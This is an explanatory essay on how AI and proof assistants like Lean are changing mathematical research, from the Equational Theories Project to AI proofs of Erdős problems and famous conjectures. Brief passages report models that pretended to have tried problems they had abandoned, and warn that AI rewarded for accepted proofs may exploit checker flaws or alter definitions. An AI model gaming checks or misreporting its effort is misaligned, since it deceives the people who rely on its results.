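In September 2024, Tao launched a project that used similar methods on unanswered questions. The project studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a magma and usually write the operation as ◇.

Addition obeys the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the operation, but subtraction does not. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. The commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 and 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

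There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each of them might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. More than fifty people worked out which are true, finishing on 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

The participants did not need a separate proof for every implication. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B cannot imply C either. Each implication also has a mirror image, which reverses the order of the operation in both laws and is true exactly when the original is. Bolan and colleagues used these rules to cut the work down to 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, which they formalized directly in Lean. These make up 2.7% of the total, and other programs worked out the rest.

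Some implications were much harder to settle than others. A computer search through all 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four elements found 524 that together refuted 61.9% of the implications. But about two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months, and several people contributed to its Lean proof of just over 4,000 lines. The participants also studied which implications hold when only finite sets are considered. When they published their paper in December 2025, one implication for finite sets was still open, along with its mirror image.

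### A counterexample from start to finish

The project's law 1286, or E1286, is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Does it imply E3, which is x = x ◇ x?

A single operation that obeys E1286 but not E3 is enough to refute the implication. Bolan and colleagues give the example x ◇ y = x + 7y, using the numbers from 0 to 10 and arithmetic modulo 11, in which you divide every result by 11 and keep the remainder.

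To test E1286, start with the innermost brackets and work outward:

- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = (8x + 7y) + 7y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y, because 14 leaves a remainder of 3
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y = x, because 56 leaves a remainder of 1 and 22 leaves 0

The result is x whatever x and y are, so the operation obeys E1286. It does not obey E3, because 1 ◇ 1 = 1 + 7 = 8. So E1286 does not imply E3.

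Finding this example takes little insight, because a computer can try every operation of the form ax + by for a range of moduli, and for modulus 11 there are only 121 choices of a and b. Whoever runs the search needs to know the two laws and how remainders work, but not why E1286 is of interest or what others on the project are doing. They could also enter the operation's table into the Finite Magma Explorer, a web tool that checks which of the 4,694 laws the operation satisfies. If the table settles an open question, the tool provides instructions for submitting it.

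The others don't need to know how the finder came up with 7, because Lean can confirm the result by checking all 121 combinations of x and y. The same operation also refutes any other implication from a law it obeys to a law it breaks, so one small contribution can settle many questions.

Proving a true implication requires an argument that covers every operation, because no number of examples is enough. Some of these arguments are very short. For example, if x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z, then x ◇ y = z ◇ w, since both sides equal x ◇ x. Others take many steps, and the participants left most of those to computers.

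### Who did what, and what the machines did

The computers mostly ran conventional automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying fixed logical rules. Provers such as Vampire assume that the statement to be proved is false and then look for a contradiction. These programs can have bugs, so the participants wrote scripts that translated the provers' output into Lean, where the kernel checked it.

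LLMs did much less. They helped write the code for the project's web tools and completed lines of Lean while people were typing. Once, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules that settled every implication from one law, and the participants then verified its guess. But Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the difficult implications, LLMs suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. Some participants had initially hoped that LLMs would write many of the proofs, but the project largely gave up on this. The publicly available models of 2024 and early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of what LLMs could contribute to a similar project now.

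The participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another, and it was right 99.7% of the time. At that rate, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million implications wrong, with no way to tell which ones. Predictions like this can help people decide what to try first, but people can't build on them as they can on a proof.

The project therefore supports the part of Tao's argument about formal verification much better than the part about LLMs. Whether it counts as evidence for AI depends on how AI is defined. Klowden and Tao count automated theorem provers as an old-fashioned kind of AI.

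Some contributors proposed new methods of proof, while others ran the theorem provers and tuned their settings. Others turned written arguments into Lean, rewrote machine-made proofs so that people could follow them, or built the web tools. Of the paper's 34 authors, seven list no affiliation and one works in biomedical engineering.

This differed somewhat from the division into six tasks that Tao later described. Many participants specialized in one method, such as searching for operations of the form ax + by, and both thought up the approach and carried it out. Formalizing was closer to a separate task, and the computer did most of the checking. Tao came up with the problem himself, starting from a question on an online forum.

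The maintainers could not specialize narrowly. They created tasks, reviewed code, repaired the automatic checks, decided how to define things in Lean and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior postdoctoral researchers of a large experiment, who have to understand the whole project but spend most of their time organizing other people's work. A maintainer needs to be good at both mathematics and software. The project had too few maintainers at first. As a result, participants developed a theory of one type of magma before they realized that Mathlib already had it, and by then it was not worth changing the code.

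With formal verification, nobody had to check every proof by hand, but a few people had to do a great deal of coordination. Their work let the others contribute without understanding the whole project.

### Which kinds of mathematics suit this approach

Tao and the other participants chose their problem partly because it suited a large group. The project's success shows that this way of working is possible, but not that it would work for most mathematics. Bolan and colleagues list several conditions that helped, and four of them are mainly about the problem itself.

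The work was *modular*, so people could settle a few implications with one technique and ignore the rest. It had *low prerequisites*, since a general familiarity with algebra was enough and the basic definitions were quick to write in Lean. It allowed *partial progress*, because a method that failed on the hardest implications might still settle thousands of easier ones. It had a *measurable goal*, so everyone could see how many implications were left. The paper also credits a shared chat forum, good visualization tools, existing theorem provers and a willingness to try methods that newcomers suggested.

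Mathematicians usually can't split a famous hard theorem into separate tasks or make partial progress on it, at least at first. Until someone finds the main idea, nobody knows which lemmas to hand out, and half of a failed proof may be useless. Volunteers could share out the proof of the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem in five-line pieces only because four experts had already found it.

Low prerequisites are rare in subjects that build on a lot of earlier theory. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leading advocate of Lean, said in the discussion with Tao that a new paper in combinatorics may need little beyond the basic assumptions of mathematics, while one in algebraic number theory can depend on thousands of pages of previous work. In a post under the name xenaproject (2023), Buzzard wrote that even stating the main theorems of some of his colleagues' recent papers in Lean would be an extremely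 long project, and he called formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem "a gigantic project".

This barrier is now lower. Lean FRO's *About*, a page by the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists Anthropic's announcement of a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. AI can now do much of the background work that used to keep such subjects out of reach. That makes it easier to write a piece of number theory in Lean, but it doesn't enable a volunteer to understand the piece.

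Measurable goals may be the hardest condition to meet in some areas. Mathematicians often work toward a better definition, a clearer explanation or a link between two subjects. Nobody can say in advance what finishing 40% of that work would mean, and a proof assistant cannot check whether it was done well. Thurston valued much of this work as highly as proving theorems, and the Equational Theories Project offers little guidance on how to share it out.

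### What the check leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematicians meant, a property known as statement fidelity. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians assume that a, b and c are not zero. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgot to exclude it could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would be right to accept this proof, but the proof would not refute Fermat's theorem, because the formal statement was a different one.

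Participants in the Equational Theories Project made mistakes of this kind, although not in Lean. The theorem prover Prover9 treats a variable as ranging over the whole formula unless the user specifies otherwise. Participants several times left out that specification and so gave Prover9 a different problem from the one they intended. It then produced false proofs of the implication that was still open for finite sets.

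People don't have to read every statement in a project equally carefully. If someone states an intermediate lemma wrongly, they may waste a volunteer's time, but they cannot make the final theorem false. Either the lemma is still enough for the next step, or that step fails to compile. The blueprint for the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem left out some standard conditions, and the contributors noticed and corrected this as they worked. People do have to check the final statement and every definition it uses. For the Equational Theories Project, that mainly meant checking the definitions of a magma and of the 4,694 laws, which is far less work than checking half a million proofs.

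Definitions can mislead even when the statement looks right. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that anyone can define a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. They can also redefine the natural numbers or addition, so that a line of code looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Klowden and Tao mention a more remote danger, that someone could subtly alter a definition in a shared library such as Mathlib, undermining every project that relies on it.

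The best protection is to agree on the statement separately from the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presents a formal statement, written for Mathlib, of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one has yet proved. An author who uses an existing statement like this cannot adjust it, even by accident, to fit the proof. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its versions of several famous theorems and conjectures. For anything else, the Lean community advises having a Lean expert confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

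A proof can also rest on assumptions it should not make. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and if two of these contradict each other, users can prove anything from them. A leftover `sorry` has a similar effect. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. An ordinary proof should need at most three standard axioms, and any others are a warning sign. The Equational Theories Project automatically checked its code for extra axioms. It also banned the command `native_decide`, which would have required people to trust Lean's large and complicated compiler as well as its kernel.

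Other mistakes occur in the parts of a project that nobody has formalized. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025) proved a result about equations in *Diophantine Equations over Z* while formalizing it in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Their main theorem involves numbers with more than 50 digits, which they calculated from a long chain of formulas. When they first published, they had formalized one main step but copied other formulas by hand into ordinary mathematical software. The numbers were wrong, and they were confident of the corrected values only after formalizing the rest. The Equational Theories Project also had an informal step, because the programs that extended its results to all 22 million implications ran outside Lean.

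The kernel itself could have a soundness bug, which would let it accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs are rare, since the kernel is small and many people have tested it, but they do occur. Lean can also skip some checks to save time. Bolan and colleagues therefore used one tool to run the results through the kernel again from the beginning. They also used a second checker, lean4lean, which does not rely on the same code and so is unlikely to have the same bug.

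These gaps matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person who finds a flaw in the checker will usually report it. An AI system trained with rewards for accepted proofs gets the same reward for exploiting the flaw as for proving the theorem, so it may learn to look for flaws. It could also make a theorem easier by changing a definition, and some AI coding tools edit statements as well as proofs. The safeguards are much the same as for human errors, but teams have to apply them every time instead of relying on good faith.

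New tools reduce how much people have to trust Lean's own code. Lean FRO lists two from 2026. Lean Kernel Arena, which went live in April, compares independent proof checkers. Comparator, released in June, runs a submitted proof in isolation and then checks it again separately. Someone still has to read the final statement and decide whether it is the theorem the team set out to prove, which requires understanding both the mathematics and the formal language.

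## Which of the six tasks can AI do?

Tao wanted to keep people in the team because AI performance is uneven across tasks. If AI became good at all six, it could run a project alone. By December 2026, AI was far better at carrying out strategies than in March, and some of its strategies surprised experts. The evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile question or explain an answer well is weaker. Those abilities are also harder to test, because no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof.

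### Generating problems

Tests of AI in mathematics usually give the system a question that someone has already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limitation in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test on unsolved problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover what a crucial lemma should say than to prove it. An AI system given a precisely stated conjecture can skip that part of the research.

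AI can turn patterns into conjectures. *A new 'golden age' of mathematics may be dawning* describes an example from Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure has to be before a certain pattern must appear. For instance, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The researchers ran large computer searches, and AI then conjectured a general pattern, proved it, and helped translate the proof into a form that a computer could check. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* dates the work to April 2026 and credits a team at Carnegie Mellon University. Conjecturing the pattern resembles looking at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and guessing that the numbers are the powers of two. This is part of generating problems, but the team had already decided what to search for.

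Experts disagree about whether AI could make that earlier decision. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of compressed sensing, a method that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask the right questions first, and the mathematician believes current AI models would not have known how. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions, according to the announcement Tao (2026) quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

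In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jacob Tsimerman said that AI would "very shortly" become superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI. Many of the other mathematicians in the article expected AI to complement human talent.

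These are opinions, not test results. In the March conversation, Chen suggested training a model only on what people knew up to a certain date, then testing whether it anticipates what they discovered next. For compressed sensing, the cutoff would be in the early 2000s, and researchers would check whether the model proposed making images from fewer scans when the prompt hadn't revealed the idea.

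Good questions may also become scarcer. In March, Tao hoped that mathematicians would publish long lists of problems, so that AI systems and amateurs could each solve some of them. By September, he warned that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumor that someone was working on a problem could set off a rush to solve it with AI, which gave mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. If solutions keep getting easier to produce, someone who specializes in finding good questions will have more to offer a team.

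### Generating strategies

Early in 2026, Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, that the models had not really succeeded on problems that required creativity. That claim became much harder to defend on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, and squashing the square until it forms two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős thought that for large n the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that by using algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the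 Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before, and mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

Other experts have recognized their own methods in AI proofs. Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer wrote that OpenAI's model had used the trick in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The model had found new uses for a method that people developed.

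Amnon Shashua, an AI entrepreneur, made a stronger claim in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. He said that a human mathematician would never have thought of the tools that Claude used on a 1979 problem about the limits of computation. That claim is hard to prove, and Shashua isn't a neutral judge, because his company also uses AI to solve open problems.

In repeated attempts for Adamczewski and Bloom, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture four times and disproved another six times. After a quick look, they thought each group of solutions contained three distinct arguments, so the model was not limited to one approach per problem. They also warn that novelty is hard to measure. A famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a known method, and experts may take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

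### Selecting a strategy

A mathematician has to decide whether to attempt a problem before choosing how to attack it, and models were bad at this decision in early 2026. In OpenAI's transcript of the March conversation, the speakers described models that ran a few quick tests, decided a problem was too hard and pretended to have tried. A model might also look up an Erdős problem online, see that it was open and stop. Two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got around this by misleading GPT-5.2 about how hard the problems were. The model could then solve some problems it would otherwise have made little progress on, but only because people had judged them worth an attempt.

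People also made important choices in joint projects. Epoch AI has a separate collection of 50 open problems, and counts one as solved by AI only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It did not count one solution because an author said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Another author said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, described a similar role. According to The Decoder, he used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in a day that would previously have taken weeks, and felt more like a conductor than "the whole orchestra".

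An AI system that works alone has to choose its own strategies, so its successes are indirect evidence that it can choose good ones. But it is difficult to tell good judgment from persistence. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's conjectures, each in only one of three attempts. Someone who can run three attempts doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. Still, more attempts only partly substitute for judgment, because another 172 attempts across 56 other conjectures all failed.

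### Executing a strategy: the Erdős problems

The Erdős problems provide a long public record of AI's progress at turning strategies into proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 to track them. In August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The solved count includes problems that people solved over many decades, so it doesn't show how many AI solved.

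At first, AI mostly found solutions that already existed. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an open problem and got a reference to a published answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Between October 2025 and early 2026, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mainly through searches like these. AI had constructed an original, valid proof in at least two cases, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026).

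People could easily mistake a solution that AI had found in the literature for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an LLM alone. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used AI to go through 700 conjectures marked as open. The team solved four and found existing solutions to nine others in the literature.

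Tao estimated in March that AI tools had solved 20 or 30 Erdős problems with fairly little human supervision. This is a rough count of original solutions, and it depends on what counts as a problem. In May, a separate DeepMind team announced that its AI agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine formal statements came from only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two remain open.

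"Little supervision" can still involve a fair amount of help. Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeated this until the result looked workable. He does not consider himself trained enough to verify the final proofs, so he and Barreto found mathematicians who could. For the January solution, they used another AI tool to formalize the proof, and a software engineer had ChatGPT write it up. The AI did nearly all the mathematics, but people chose the problem, kept the process going and found out whether the answer was new.

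### Why neglected problems came first

Bloom had criticized using his website to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Human experts could probably have solved some of these problems but had never had a reason to spend the time.

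Tao gave much the same explanation in March. Erdős posed a thousand problems to stimulate discussion, and "they weren't all winners". Many of the less popular ones had almost no later research. AI did well because it could be used on hundreds of problems that people had ignored. The subject matter also helped. According to Quanta Magazine, most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to LLMs than other areas.

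Neglect doesn't explain all of AI's successes, because AI has also solved problems that experts had studied closely. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open conjectures that Bloom considered among the hardest and most interesting left on his site. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the answer in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance, and had to submit a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

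With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, even though its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier examples had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers in the set, the largest can be as small a percentage of 2ⁿ as you like.

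The model's performance was uneven even within this list. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, once for only $47, but failed every time on most of the others. Some of these failures may be due to background material missing from Mathlib rather than the model's weakness at mathematics, so the test probably understates how well it could do with ordinary written proofs.

### From neglected problems to famous ones

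In March, Tao said that AI had not really helped with the problems that mathematicians had already worked on hardest. By the summer, that was no longer true. By August, AI had solved the unit distance problem and two others, all of which Bloom describes as famous in their fields, with numerous papers and partial results behind them. The other two were among ten advances made with an early version of Astra, which OpenAI announced on 1 August. All ten together took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

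In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) wrote that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, some of them prominent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that the results OpenAI released in October appeared to include solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked highest. Because AI systems produced the ranking, it is only a rough guide to what mathematicians care about.

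Most of the October results were general proofs. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, and Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though computers have long been good at searching.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had made in 1991. It is about how sharply waves can focus. When a circular ripple traveling inward across a pond reaches the center, it forms a tall spike for an instant and then spreads out again. Sogge conjectured that this extreme focusing cannot last, so a wave is much less sharply focused on average over a short period than at its most focused moment.

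The precise conjecture concerns how smooth the starting wave must be, counted in derivatives, to keep the later wave under control. If the wave travels in d dimensions and its size is measured by averaging its p-th power, controlling it at the worst moment requires (d − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. Averaging over time as well should reduce this requirement by almost 1/p of a derivative whenever p is at least 2d/(d − 1). In two dimensions with p = 4, for example, averaging over time reduces the requirement from a quarter of a derivative to almost zero.

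Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) notes that people had previously proved that conjecture only in up to three dimensions.

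The local smoothing conjecture belongs to harmonic analysis, one of Tao's own research areas, and leading experts had worked on it for decades, so it is a much stronger test of his March remark than another forgotten Erdős problem would have been. AI later helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI can still fail unpredictably at execution, but a team can no longer assume that its hardest technical step needs a person.

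### Verifying the result

AI can now translate many of its own proofs into Lean, but people still have to check that the formal statements are correct. For 17 of the problems in their test, Adamczewski and Bloom had AI draft the formal statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. The website Left to Solve, which launched in November 2026, lets volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. Some of these agents produced valid proofs for incorrectly stated questions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

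A correct formal proof can also come with a paper that explains a different argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reported. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

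### Communicating the result

In the August essay, Tao described AI's record on explaining proofs as mixed. AI-generated papers had nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but they often explained trivial steps at length and covered the most interesting ones too briefly, or even obscured them. They also tended to omit the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth their time, and an explanation of how the result related to earlier work.

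Tao expected AI to get better at this but worried that its writing could become too polished. A text that makes every step look equally easy may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read. Papers written by people usually contain signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao reproduced a page from a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes from his youth. Working through such papers had taught him how Bourgain thought.

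Experts had more basic complaints about the Navier–Stokes paper. James Maynard told NPR that it was very hard to extract any understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting before it could help the field. Peter Woit complained in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI's October papers were so badly organized that even finding the relevant ones was hard.

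These criticisms come from people reading particular papers, and a controlled comparison would be better evidence. The First Proof project came close to one. Its referees assessed both exposition and correctness, and they passed AI solutions to seven of ten problems. However, the pass rate combines the two qualities, so it does not measure the writing separately.

Mathematicians can sometimes learn from AI despite bad exposition. About a week after OpenAI announced its unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, adapted techniques from the proof to disprove a version of another major conjecture. They had some help understanding the proof from a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians presented a streamlined version.

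Some people already concentrate on this kind of rewriting. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time. He told Quanta Magazine that AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is and deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He tries to understand its ideas, and simplifies and generalizes them into proofs he considers easier to read. In October, OpenAI published its local smoothing proof and left researchers to explain it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

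### Building theories and finding definitions

Tao's six tasks describe work on a problem, but mathematicians also build theories and look for good definitions. For example, they don't count 1 as a prime number. If they did, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so it would no longer be true that every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization. The usual definition is better because it makes such theorems simpler, but nobody can prove that a definition is the right one, and Lean would accept either.

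Tao said in March that this made theories and definitions much harder to verify than solutions. The August essay argued that AI was least suited to the slow work of turning a first proof into part of the standard theory. This involves finding the right level of generality, replacing the first proof with a better one and connecting the result to its neighbors. The community then has to agree on the outcome. Bloom did a little of this with GPT-6 Astra's answer to Erdős's 1931 problem. The model's proof used matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

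In that one example, a person improved on an AI proof, but this doesn't rule out that AI could have found the better version. Tsimerman's prediction, if correct, would apply to this work too. A fair test could take years because the value of a theory depends on what others later do with it.

The table shows how the six tasks stood in December 2026.

| Task | What AI does now | What people still do | Strength of evidence |
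|---|---|---|---|
| Generating problems | Finds patterns in data and turns them into conjectures | Decide what to study and which questions matter | Weak: a few examples and conflicting expert opinions |
| Generating strategies | Applies known methods in unexpected places and can find several routes to the same result | Supply techniques and ideas for AI to build on | Fairly strong: correct proofs that experts found original, though novelty is hard to measure |
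| Selecting a strategy | Chooses its own approach when working alone, sometimes succeeding only after several attempts | Judge what is worth trying and make key decisions in joint projects | Weak: mostly indirect |
| Executing a strategy | Proves and disproves famous conjectures, but fails unpredictably on others | Simplify and extend the results, and work on problems that AI cannot yet solve | Strong: computer-checked proofs and a controlled test |
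| Verifying the result | Translates proofs into Lean, where the kernel checks them | Check that the formal statement is the intended one and that the paper matches the proof | Strong for the logical steps, weaker for what they mean |
| Communicating the result | Writes fluent papers that often hide the main ideas | Explain and simplify proofs, and connect them to earlier work | Moderate: consistent expert criticism, but little separate measurement of the writing |

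## What happens when AI produces strategies faster than they can be checked?

Untested strategies pile up, and a team may find fewer good ones than it did when people supplied a handful of ideas. How bad this gets depends on how many poor strategies the team can discard before an expert has to read them. AI has become much more reliable since Tao warned of this in March 2026, and computers now check many of its proofs. But experts still have to read whatever isn't discarded, and faster AI output doesn't speed up their reading.

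### Tao's warning and his rule

Tao later generalized his warning about automating strategies without automating their verification. According to OpenAI's transcript, he said the amount of automation a team can usefully adopt before the output becomes slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Slop is AI output produced in large amounts without adequate checking. Tao also said that every workflow has a limit beyond which AI causes more problems than it solves, and that the ability to verify is one of the main things that determine this limit.

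Tao gave a historical example in a podcast interview the same month, Dwarkesh Patel's *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* (2026). The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that the sizes of the planets' orbits came from nesting the five regular solids, such as the cube, inside one another. He thought the theory was beautiful, but it differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by about 10%. Kepler tried many more ideas before he found that the orbits were ellipses. Brahe's data were ten times more precise than any before, and Tao thought Kepler could not have succeeded without them. People celebrate Kepler for his ideas, but Tao wanted them to celebrate Brahe too, because he considered ideas slop without an equal amount of verification.

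In the same interview, Tao said that people could now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, but would then have to verify and evaluate them all (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

### Why a strategy is harder to check than a proof

Lean can check by fixed rules whether each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones. A computer can also check some answers that are not proofs. If someone claims to have placed 100 points so that 400 pairs are exactly one unit apart, a program can count the pairs.

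A strategy such as "write the sum as a formula and factor it" is closer to a forecast, and is neither true nor false. It is good if someone can turn it into a proof with a reasonable amount of work, and judging that in advance takes experience of similar problems. Finding a proof shows that the strategy works, but a failed attempt may mean only that the person missed a trick.

Conjectures are easier to judge in one respect, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample. But failing to find one doesn't show whether the conjecture deserves attention. For example, "Every power of two greater than 1 is even" is true but uninteresting. Definitions are harder still to judge, since they aren't true or false. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI on unpublished research problems. They tested only proofs because, they wrote, they had no concrete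 proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

A team that has tested its filter only on human ideas may also overestimate how well it will work on AI-generated ones. Tao pointed out that many verification systems work well until someone trains AI specifically to satisfy them. In his example, an AI trained to match a supercomputer's weather simulation may at some point exploit a quirk of the simulation that has nothing to do with the weather.

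### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A team of mathematicians thinks of five strategies a week, and 20% of them are sound, meaning that they would lead to a proof. An expert has time to assess up to ten a week, so they read all five and find the sound one.

The team then switches to an AI system that produces 200 strategies a week, of which 2% are sound. There are now four sound strategies a week instead of one. But the expert can still read only ten strategies a week, and ten picked at random will contain 0.2 sound ones on average, or one every five weeks. The backlog grows by 190 strategies a week.

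Now suppose the team adds an automatic filter that passes every sound strategy and 5% of the unsound ones. It lets through the four sound strategies and about ten of the 196 unsound ones. The expert reads ten of these roughly 14 strategies and finds about three that are sound.

| | Strategies per week | Sound ones among them | Read by the expert | Sound ones found | Growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
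| People only | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| AI, no filter | 200 | 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 190 |
| AI with filter | 200 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 | 4 |

With a weaker filter that let through 18% of the unsound strategies, the expert would find one sound strategy a week, the same as before. If the filter let through more, the team would have done better to keep its five human ideas.

### Is "proportionate" the right word?

Let p be the share of strategies that are sound, t the share of sound strategies that the filter passes, and f the share of unsound ones that it passes by mistake. Then the share of sound strategies among those that pass is:

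p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

In the example, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%. The filter raises the share of sound strategies from 2% to 29%.

Tao's word fits well if extra automation adds only bad strategies. Suppose AI produced ten times as many strategies, 2,000 a week, and still only four were sound. For 29% of the strategies that pass the filter to still be sound, the filter would have to let through 0.5% of the unsound ones instead of 5%.

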